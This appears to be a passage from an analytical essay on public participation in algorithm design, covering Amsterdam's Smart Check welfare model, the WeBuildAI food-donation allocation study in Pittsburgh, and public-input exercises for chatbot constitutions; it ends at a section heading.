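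Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes. Such biases would be hard to detect. He thought the city had taken "something that is fundamentally a bad idea" and used every tool on it that advocates of responsible AI recommend.

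Elected politicians had less warning than the Participation Council. City council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing her and her colleagues rather than asking them to decide.

### Two readings of the pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model screened all incoming applications from June to August. It processed nearly 1,600, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

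Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. They also found that the bias had changed direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked for.

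The journalists' account is better documented because they published figures for each group. However, the city calculated those figures, since privacy law prevented it from releasing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The joint article also describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely. If it did, nobody could compare the model and the caseworkers on the same applications, so any claim about which was better is weaker.

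The accounts of bias differ less than they seem to. Suppose 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the difference is 16 people and could easily arise by chance. Either an analyst who called this result inconclusive or a journalist who called it a warning sign would have a point. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

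Some of the poor performance probably came from the threshold, which Lighthouse Reports suggests was too low for a population in which far fewer applications needed investigation than in the training data. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias had reversed. De Koning and others on the project wanted to keep testing for about 12 more months.

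*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the government's public Algorithm Register, still gives a more favourable picture. It marks the algorithm as "out of use" but lists better detection and more equal treatment among the advantages. The city expected these benefits before the pilot, and the pilot did not confirm them.

### Whether the advice helped to end the project

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended that the city stop the pilot. He argued that the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". In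 April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision.

Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check, and says the city council's concerns at the end "reflected" those of the Participation Council. The first claim has some support, since both accounts say the advice led the team to remove variables. But that claim presents the advice as a success even though the city rejected its main recommendation. The similarity between the two councils' concerns also doesn't show that the city council got its concerns from the Participation Council.

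The advice may have had some indirect effect, because it put on record a formal objection that opponents could have quoted against the alderman if he had continued. But neither account reports that he cited it. The childcare scandal had already made discrimination politically dangerous, and the project team knew before the pilot that it would lose the project if it could not correct the bias. The pilot's results and de Zwart's recommendation also came just before the decision, when the advice was 20 months old.

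If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the algorithm, even though the objections about privacy and democratic control would have been just as strong. The Participation Council was largely proved right about discrimination, but its advice was therefore not what caused the city to drop the algorithm, and the city never answered the council's other objections.

The Participation Council was right to ask the city to abandon Smart Check, but the pilot went ahead. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and some applicants were investigated because of it. The city said it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled talking with a colleague about other uses for the money, such as hiring more people to contact residents in person. Van der Vliet and other advocates would rather have worked on the rising cost of living, the paperwork and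 the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. None of these alternatives was on the agenda when staff presented Smart Check in 2021.

### The case for going ahead

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check. He said that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. If he was right, a veto would have ended the project before the city had any evidence about it. But the members' fear was reasonable after the last scandal, and they gave reasons that anyone could assess. If staff were sure from the start that the council would refuse, they could only have been consulting it about the details.

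A stronger argument is that ending Smart Check left the work to caseworkers whose own decisions were biased. While testing the model, the city had found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called leaving them in charge "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

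When the journalists asked Van der Vliet whether the old process discriminated, she answered that her group had always said it did. Her position was consistent, but it shows a weakness of vetoes, which can stop a new system but cannot repair the one already in use. The Participation Council could have advised the city to reform its caseworkers' screening, but the city could have declined that advice too.

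### What happened to the Participation Council

On 12 December 2023, within weeks of the alderman's announcement, the executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The official explanation, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), is that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason, although the timing invites suspicion, and the 2015 ordinance required an evaluation every three years anyway. The body that had first advised against the algorithm therefore no longer existed when the city council took its final decision in April. In the meantime, the city said it would consult client organisations on important decisions, but no ordinance governed how.

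A successor followed a year later, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The executive appoints its six to twelve members, who have more administrative help than their predecessors had. As before, the council can only advise, and the executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who dealt with Smart Check as a council member.

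### Why asking the general public is not a substitute

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how closely the general public's views match those of people on benefits. This matters if a city that found a recipients' council too emotional decides to survey all its residents instead. The researchers ran three online surveys with 3,249 participants. In each, they randomly assigned people to answer either for themselves or as they thought the other group would.

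| Survey | Participants | What they judged | Claimants compared with non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987, of whom 20% claimed welfare | A public servant, or an AI that was 1 to 6 weeks faster but made 5–30% more wrongful rejections | 5.9 points less willing to use AI, on a 100-point scale |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462, of whom 48% claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes | A public servant, or an AI that was up to 3 weeks faster but made up to 20% more wrongful rejections | 5.7 points less willing |
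| US, December 2024 | 800, about half of them claimants | Pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and wrongful rejections | Gave speed about half as much weight |

On average, participants in the first US survey would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and those in the UK would accept 5 points more. These averages hid the difference between claimants and non-claimants. In the US survey, the two groups were 5.9 points apart and four in five participants were non-claimants, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants'. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, a small minority of its residents, so a survey of the whole city would give their views even less weight.

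Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI, by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 points in the UK, where they earned £0.03 for each prediction within five points of the true average. Knowing claimants, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not noticeably improve their predictions. UK claimants predicted non-claimants' views with no significant error. Dong and colleagues conclude that governments should involve potential claimants directly rather than rely on other people's sympathy for them.

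The findings support having a body like the Participation Council, but they do not show that it spoke for most recipients. Van der Vliet's remark that "everyone was against it" referred to the council's members. Claimants in the surveys were more sceptical of AI than other people, but the gap was modest, and many of them still valued faster decisions. The surveys also posed hypothetical choices about accepting more wrongful rejections in exchange for faster payments, which was not the choice in Amsterdam. *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a Max Planck Society press release about the study, opens with Smart Check, but that system selected people for investigation, and staff made the final decision.

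### What a Participation Ledger would have changed

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani proposes a Participation Ledger, a record that would link each public contribution to the changes it caused. Each change would come with a test that staff could rerun on later versions to check that the problem had not returned. Community representatives could hold "Capability Vouchers" to restrict or pause a function of the system. Contributors could earn credits, convertible into pay, when their tests caught a fault. Mushkani derived the design from the documents of four urban AI projects, only one of which specified how it paid participants. Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service.

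In Amsterdam, the ledger would have recorded the objection to using age as a variable and linked it to the variable's removal. It could also have listed the recommendation to stop, with no change linked to it. Readers could then have seen which part of the advice the city followed. The ledger would not have shown whether the advice helped end the project, because its links record only what an organisation's own staff say influenced them, and staff who believed participation had been crucial could have recorded that belief.

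The repeatable tests would have made less difference. A test based on the Participation Council's worry about discrimination could have required that the model not wrongly flag one group more often than another. The first model would have failed it in May 2022, the reweighted model would have passed for nationality, and the pilot would have failed again in 2023. The city ran much the same checks without a ledger and got the same results. No test could have expressed the members' main objection, because they did not want even a better version of Smart Check.

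If the Participation Council had held a voucher covering the use of Smart Check on real applicants, it could have blocked the pilot in March 2022. But a voucher works only if the organisation running the system has agreed to honour it, and Amsterdam had given the council only the right to advise. The city would have had to grant a power to block, such as some works councils hold by law, before the ledger could record anyone using it.

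The city council's step is the one most likely to have gone differently without any new power. IJmker and her colleagues learned about Smart Check a year after the Participation Council advised against it. With access to a ledger, they could have read the advice in spring 2022 and questioned the alderman while the model was still failing its first tests.

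## A food charity's algorithm built from stakeholders' votes

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise on Smart Check, but its members' judgements never became part of the algorithm. Researchers in Pittsburgh tried to build an algorithm from such judgements. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes their method, in which each participant helps to make a computer model of their own preferences, and the models then vote on every decision. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops, schools and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. The algorithm was meant to recommend which organisation should receive each donation.

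### What the charity left open

Until then, dispatchers employed by the charity had chosen the recipients. Each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. This imbalance was unplanned and arose partly because dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently. According to Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, an account from the charity's software platform, a donation might also go to the first organisation that answered the phone, which favoured those with someone available to answer.

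The charity had decided to use an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread donations more fairly, but it was unsure how to balance fairness against driving time. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favours better-off neighbourhoods. Sending it to poorer neighbourhoods can mean longer drives and more work to find a driver. The participants' task was to say how much each consideration should count.

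All three employees who oversaw the matching took part. The charity emailed its contacts to find the others, who were staff from eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single participant) and six people who worked for donors. The researchers paid them $10 an hour. All were white except one, who was Asian, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. Fifteen participants completed every individual session. The other eight dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed.

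The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these clients knew little about how donations reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations served as human proxies for them. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle, but the argument about knowledge is weaker, because a client who knows nothing about dispatching may still know whether the food arrives on a day when she can collect it.

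### Modelling one person's preferences

Every model used the same list of factors. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied what the charity's stakeholders considered fair, and Lizarondo herself worked for the charity. From the factors that people mentioned, the WeBuildAI researchers kept the most frequent ones for which they had reliable data:

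- travel time from donor to recipient
- number of clients the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- donations it received in the past three months
- whether the food is common, such as bread, or uncommon, such as meat

They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers.

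In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. A web page showed two invented recipients with different values for the factors, and the participant chose which should get the donation. The researchers then fitted a model to the answers. It scores a recipient by multiplying the value of each factor by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a volunteer's answers imply a weight of −2 for travel time and +3 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty rate of 0.3 scores −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. A distant one with a travel time of 0.6 and a poverty rate of 0.9 scores −1.2 + 2.7 = 1.5, so the model ranks it higher.

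People are not perfectly consistent, so the method treats each judgement as the score plus some random variation. Under this model, two recipients with nearly equal scores each have about an even chance of being chosen, and the higher-scoring recipient's chance rises as the gap widens. The fitting procedure finds the weights that best account for all of a person's answers.

Participants could also write a model by hand. In a second session, they gave points to different levels of each factor, tried their rules on a few comparisons and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could refit these participants' first models. The 15 who remained compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose the handwritten one.

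Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten ones 78%, compared with about 50% for guessing. But one volunteer's fitted model predicted only 56% of her answers, while her handwritten rules predicted 80%. An employee of a recipient organisation chose his handwritten model even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted one predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, and he didn't trust his own pairwise answers.

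### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The Borda count, a voting rule, combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the first in each model's ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The recipient with the highest total ranks first overall.

In an invented case, a dispatcher, a pantry worker and a volunteer vote on three recipients. The dispatcher cares mostly about distance, while the other two care more about need.

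| | Nearby pantry | Shelter across town | Kitchen in the poorest district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's points | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry worker's points | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer's points | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total with one vote each | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Total with 46, 24 and 19 votes | **111** | 70 | 86 |

When the three people have one vote each, the kitchen wins. In the last row, the dispatcher has 46 votes, the pantry worker 24 and the volunteer 19, and the nearby pantry wins easily, though nobody's preferences have changed. If the other two split the remaining votes equally, the nearby pantry wins once the dispatcher holds more than three-sevenths of the votes, about 43%.

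The list of candidates can also decide the result. Suppose each voter has one vote again and two organisations are added. The dispatcher ranks both just above the kitchen, and the other voters rank them last. With first place now worth four points, the pantry gets 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and the kitchen gets 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. The pantry wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of the pantry against the kitchen. Whoever decides which organisations are eligible therefore also has some influence over the winner.

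The last row of the table shows how many of the study's 100 votes went to staff, recipient organisations and volunteers. Donors had the remaining 11. Each group's votes were divided equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Votes for the group | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
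| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One member of the charity's staff counted for as much as five people from recipient organisations or eight from donors. The researchers set these weights by averaging what the participants proposed. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a person's role. Thirteen of 15 gave the staff the most weight because the staff knew the whole operation. Nearly all, including the donors themselves, gave the least or joint-least weight to donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

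Few projects let participants decide how much each vote counts. The donors were modest about their own share of the vote, which suggests that people were not simply favouring themselves. But the staff helped to set the weights, and recipient organisations may have been reluctant to propose a small share for the charity because they rely on it for food. The clients had no part in the discussion.

The vote also produced only a recommendation. A screen showed the dispatcher the top twelve organisations, with their Borda scores and their average rank in each stakeholder group, and the dispatcher picked one. Almost all participants liked having a person make the final choice, since a dispatcher might know things that were not in the model, such as which organisation makes peach pies. But this left the staff with 46% of the votes and the power to disregard the result. One employee said she might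 use the other groups' rankings to break a tie between two similar organisations.

### Results on past donations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity received between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
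| Gini index (0 = all organisations get the same number, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On these figures, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. But it worked under easier conditions than the dispatchers did. The simulation checked only opening hours and whether an organisation accepted that type of food. In practice, an organisation might also turn down a delivery, or no volunteer might want the trip.

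The comparison also cannot show how much of the improvement came from participation. A program that picked recipients at random, without anyone's participation, spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. It did not favour poorer areas, but a formula written quickly by one dispatcher might have, and Lee and colleagues did not test one. A fair comparison would use an algorithm built by the charity's staff alone from the same factors.

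A later analysis suggests that such an algorithm might not have been very different. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, who had also worked on the original study, fitted new preference models to the participants' choices. They found that participants disagreed mostly about how much weight to give each consideration, and much less about which way it should count. As a result, the group would have lost only a limited share of the benefit it could have had, even under a rule equivalent to choosing one participant at random for each decision and following that person's wishes.

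The choice of voting weights may therefore have mattered less in Pittsburgh than in the three-voter example. However, the people who agreed with one another had all answered a charity's email, and most were white and well educated. Nobody asked clients whether they shared those views.

### What changed for participants and staff

Everyone interviewed said that including several groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. A volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help said he now trusted it "wholeheartedly".

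These answers are believable but limited as evidence of fairness. They come from the people who stayed for a year, and the researchers who had built the system interviewed them. One donor considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to trust the researchers. The study also had no comparison group that only received an explanation of the algorithm.

One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it together. She hoped the staff would notice the difference and reconsider, but the process gave her no way to make them do so.

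The staff did learn from their models that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones, and that they disagreed about poverty and income. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee wondered whether she had been listening mainly to the people who complained. A charity could act on that finding without using the algorithm, for instance by offering longer trips to volunteers who don't mind them.

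### Whether the charity used the algorithm

The researchers connected the recommendation screen to the charity's existing software for the study and described deployment as their next step. Food Rescue Hero later reported working with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn to identify the most important data for choosing recipients, aiming for faster dispatching and fairer distribution. This shows that the charity kept pursuing the goal, but it is not evidence that the 23 models' votes were ever used to allocate a live donation, since a dispatch tool can use the same data without anyone's vote.

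Later research with the charity has also dealt with other parts of its work. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* addresses the uncertainty of relying on volunteers for deliveries, and *RescueLens* (2025) uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback. The case for WeBuildAI as a way of sharing power therefore rests on a simulation and interviews, which cannot show whether dispatchers would have followed the votes on a busy afternoon or what would have happened when a recipient complained.

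### Options that someone else has set

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use school admissions in San Francisco to argue that ranking fixed options gives people too little say. From 2011, families there ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. The school district wanted diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but by 2018 the system had made so little progress toward these goals that the district voted to redesign it.

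Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents. They dispute three assumptions behind such systems: that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture everything they care about, and that adding them up shows what is best for the group. Parents spent a lot of time on school tours and confusing websites, and relied on advice from people they knew. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a few schools, which often had more pupils like their own children. Families without a car could not realistically choose schools that no bus served.

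The district's African American Parent Advisory Council asked for high-quality programmes in neglected neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school. Parents could not express that request by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

The same objection applies in part to WeBuildAI. A participant could make poverty count for twice as much as distance, but could not use the model to propose that the charity hire another dispatcher or ask clients what they would like to eat. But the participants had more control than San Francisco's parents. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, observe that in most allocation systems people report which items they want but cannot influence the designer's goal. In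 Pittsburgh, the participants' weights determined the algorithm's goal, and the factors they weighted came from earlier research with stakeholders.

Robertson and Salehi cite WeBuildAI as an example of letting people influence a system's settings as well as its results. They accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources, but they also want public discussion, including about which factors the algorithm should consider. The charity's staff, donors and volunteers may have roughly equal power, but its clients have less.

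### Preferences that change after the vote

Delgado and colleagues' interviewee described shifting preferences, which also appeared in Pittsburgh. One volunteer favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others. When he wrote his rules, he decided that size should not matter.

The method of asking also affected the answers. One of the charity's employees gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote rules, but concentrated on travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. Neither model was a mistake, since one reflected her ideals and the other the demands of her job. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons, which put travel time and the date of the last donation first. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines how the format in which people state preferences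 affects this kind of participation.

Delgado and colleagues noted in their 2021 workshop paper that one such model would keep voting for an unspecified time, even if its owner's preferences changed. In Pittsburgh, the final algorithm included the models of the eight people who had dropped out early. Under the group weights, these models held about 19.5 of the 100 votes, and they included four of the six donors' models. None of the eight people had taken part in the final comparison of models, so they never confirmed that their models represented them well.

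The main reply is that nobody could vote in person on every delivery. For the 1,760 donations in the test, 23 people would have had to fill in 40,480 ballots in five months, many of them ranking hundreds of organisations. Without the models, the dispatchers would have gone on deciding alone. This is a strong argument for delegating the votes, but not for doing so indefinitely. Lee and colleagues considered an open system in which people could join at any time and update their models. A charity could also let each model expire after a year unless its owner reviewed a sample of its decisions and renewed it. The review would take an evening and give participants a regular opportunity to withdraw.

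### Political choices inside the arithmetic

Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, makes a more general criticism of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for turning people's preferences into collective results. She examines Boston, where economists helped to redesign the algorithm that assigned children to public schools. She argues that such designs can put into practice an elaborate theory of what justice would require in ideal conditions, which may differ from what policymakers were trying to achieve. She calls mechanism design a possible "technology of depoliticization" because it can make a political question look technical, and people may then find the policy harder to criticise on moral grounds.

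WeBuildAI has a small gap of this kind. Lee and colleagues define equity as giving donations to recipients with greater need, but the Gini index measures whether organisations receive equal numbers of donations. The participants included staff from an after-school programme with 20 clients and a food pantry with 500. For a perfect Gini score, both would have to receive the same number of carloads, which is hard to defend as a response to need. The researchers reported poverty and income separately, so they did not hide the difference. Still, a charity that used the Gini index as its target would be choosing one idea of fairness over another, perhaps without discussion.

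The group weights are a clearer case, because giving the staff 46 votes is a constitutional decision, like giving one chamber of a parliament more seats. The screen showed dispatchers how each group had ranked an organisation, but someone who saw only the final list would not know that different weights could have changed it. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, says that every technical choice in learning from preferences is also a choice about fairness.

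Before the algorithm, however, the politics were even harder to see. Dispatchers gave most donations to a fifth of the organisations out of habit and convenience, which no one had voted for. Written weights at least give critics a number to dispute. Wojtowicz and colleagues defend explicit rules on similar grounds. They also show mathematically that a rule giving everyone a fixed share of the votes can fail a minority if a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. One remedy is to guarantee every participant a minimum benefit, though a higher minimum reduces the group's average benefit more. They concede that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them, and leave open who that should be.

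In Pittsburgh the participants chose the weights, which answers part of Hitzig's criticism. To answer the rest, the charity would have had to let them reopen the decision after seeing which organisations had gained and lost.

### When a language model takes the participant's place

A WeBuildAI model is built with a real person, who answers questions, inspects the result and can reject it. A team that instead asked a language model to respond as a Pittsburgh food-bank client would have no such person. Simulating clients this way is tempting because it is quick and seems to reach people who are hard to contact, as the charity's clients were.

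The only way to check whether a simulated client resembles real clients is to ask both the same questions, as the Pittsburgh researchers did with their 50 new comparisons. A team that cannot reach a group therefore cannot check its simulation of that group. Even a simulation with high average accuracy can be wrong about a whole minority. Suppose 80 of 100 clients want daytime deliveries, and the other 20 work during the day and need evening deliveries. A simulation that answered "daytime" for everyone would be 80% accurate but wrong about every client who needs evening deliveries.

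There is some reason to expect such errors. Dong and colleagues found that outsiders misjudged welfare claimants' views of AI, and a language model that learned about a group largely from outsiders' writing might make the same mistakes.

Revel and Pénigaud, writing about AI tools for finding common ground among people's preferences, point out that preferences depend on the setting in which people decide and that researchers can seldom capture them objectively. They see a role for these tools in discovering what a group might agree on, but warn against making the results binding. A charity might reasonably use simulated clients to find confusing questions before a real survey. It could also use a language model to organise comments from real people, as *RescueLens* does with volunteers' feedback.

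Even a perfectly accurate simulation would leave out the participant's ability to refuse. A language model can write an objection if prompted, but the team can delete it and run the program again. The volunteer who lost some of her trust in 412 Food Rescue could have stopped driving for it, and the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council walked out and later told journalists why.

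## Public input and paid feedback in the making of chatbots

The 23 people who built models in Pittsburgh all dealt with one charity and one kind of decision. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about tax, illness, homework and elections in many countries, and its answers can affect people who never use it. Two companies have asked members of the public how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an exercise in 2023 with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one in 2025. Each involved about 1,000 people. Paid workers who compare chatbots' answers also shape how they behave, though companies usually hire these workers as labour and don't consult them.

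### How ratings and written rules train a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a large amount of writing. It can then write fluently, but it may fail to answer a question or may repeat abuse from its training data. Developers then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a worker would pick. The chatbot then answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

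The Pittsburgh researchers also fitted models to choices between pairs, but they fitted a separate model for each participant. A reward model usually combines everyone's choices. If 70 of 100 workers prefer a blunt answer and 30 a gentle one, the blunt answer gets the higher score, and the chatbot becomes blunter with everyone.

In a variant called Constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced some of the human choices with a list of written principles, which it calls a constitution. A model reads two answers alongside a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its picks train the reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list far more easily than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers. A list is also easier for the public to help write.

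### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one model on a constitution drawn from public input and another on Anthropic's own. Through a survey company, they recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race because the company did not track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded some people affected by chatbots, since an employer can use a chatbot to sort job applications from people who have never heard of one.

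Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

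They could therefore propose rules in their own words, which the food charity's stakeholders could not do in their pairwise comparisons. But the researchers decided what to do with the proposals. They first removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because a new constitution could not give the model a way to report anything. That was technically sensible, but it excluded any rule that would have required the company to build something.

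The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two clusters with similar voting patterns, one about twice the size of the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each cluster that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. The resulting cutoff score was 0.723. The statements in the table are invented.

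| Statement | Larger cluster agreeing | Smaller cluster agreeing | All participants agreeing | Consensus score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | Out |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | In |
| C | 70% | 100% | 80% | 0.70 | Out |

The test was much stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Statements A and C fail despite support from at least four in five participants. The measure protects each cluster from rules that many of its members reject. It does less for people who need a rule that others care little about, as statement C shows. The clusters reflect voting patterns, so they need not match any group with a particular stake in the outcome. If 20 blind participants all belonged to the smaller cluster and voted against a statement, they would lower agreement in that cluster by only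 about six percentage points.

The votes were also thinly spread. Even if all 38,252 had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139, roughly 46 of them from the smaller cluster. A few voters could have decided whether a borderline statement passed.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. To limit their own influence, two or three people sorted the statements independently and settled disagreements by consensus. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

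### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained the two models identically except for the constitutions. Both even used the same human ratings for helpfulness.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
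| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher for every political group |

The last row is surprising, since the public constitution came from a broad sample of Americans. Huang and colleagues think its emphasis on impartiality made the model decline political questions more often, whereas survey respondents seldom decline. The same model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

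Raters also compared the models for harm, and the scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant. It is also unclear which model did better, because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model, but weaker evidence that the improvement required public input. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by adding their own principles on disability and impartiality, but nobody trained a model to test this. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

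The public's principles had little effect on Anthropic's released products. The company adopted one of them, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models of 2024. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) point out that Anthropic took only this one even though it acknowledged that the two constitutions overlapped little. They place the exercise at the consultative end of Delgado and colleagues' scale, which seems right for the released product. Participants had more influence in the experiment itself, because their statements and votes largely determined the content of a constitution that the researchers used. But the invitation had asked them to help pick rules for "our AI Chatbot", and many probably expected more than one principle to reach it.

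### OpenAI's rankings

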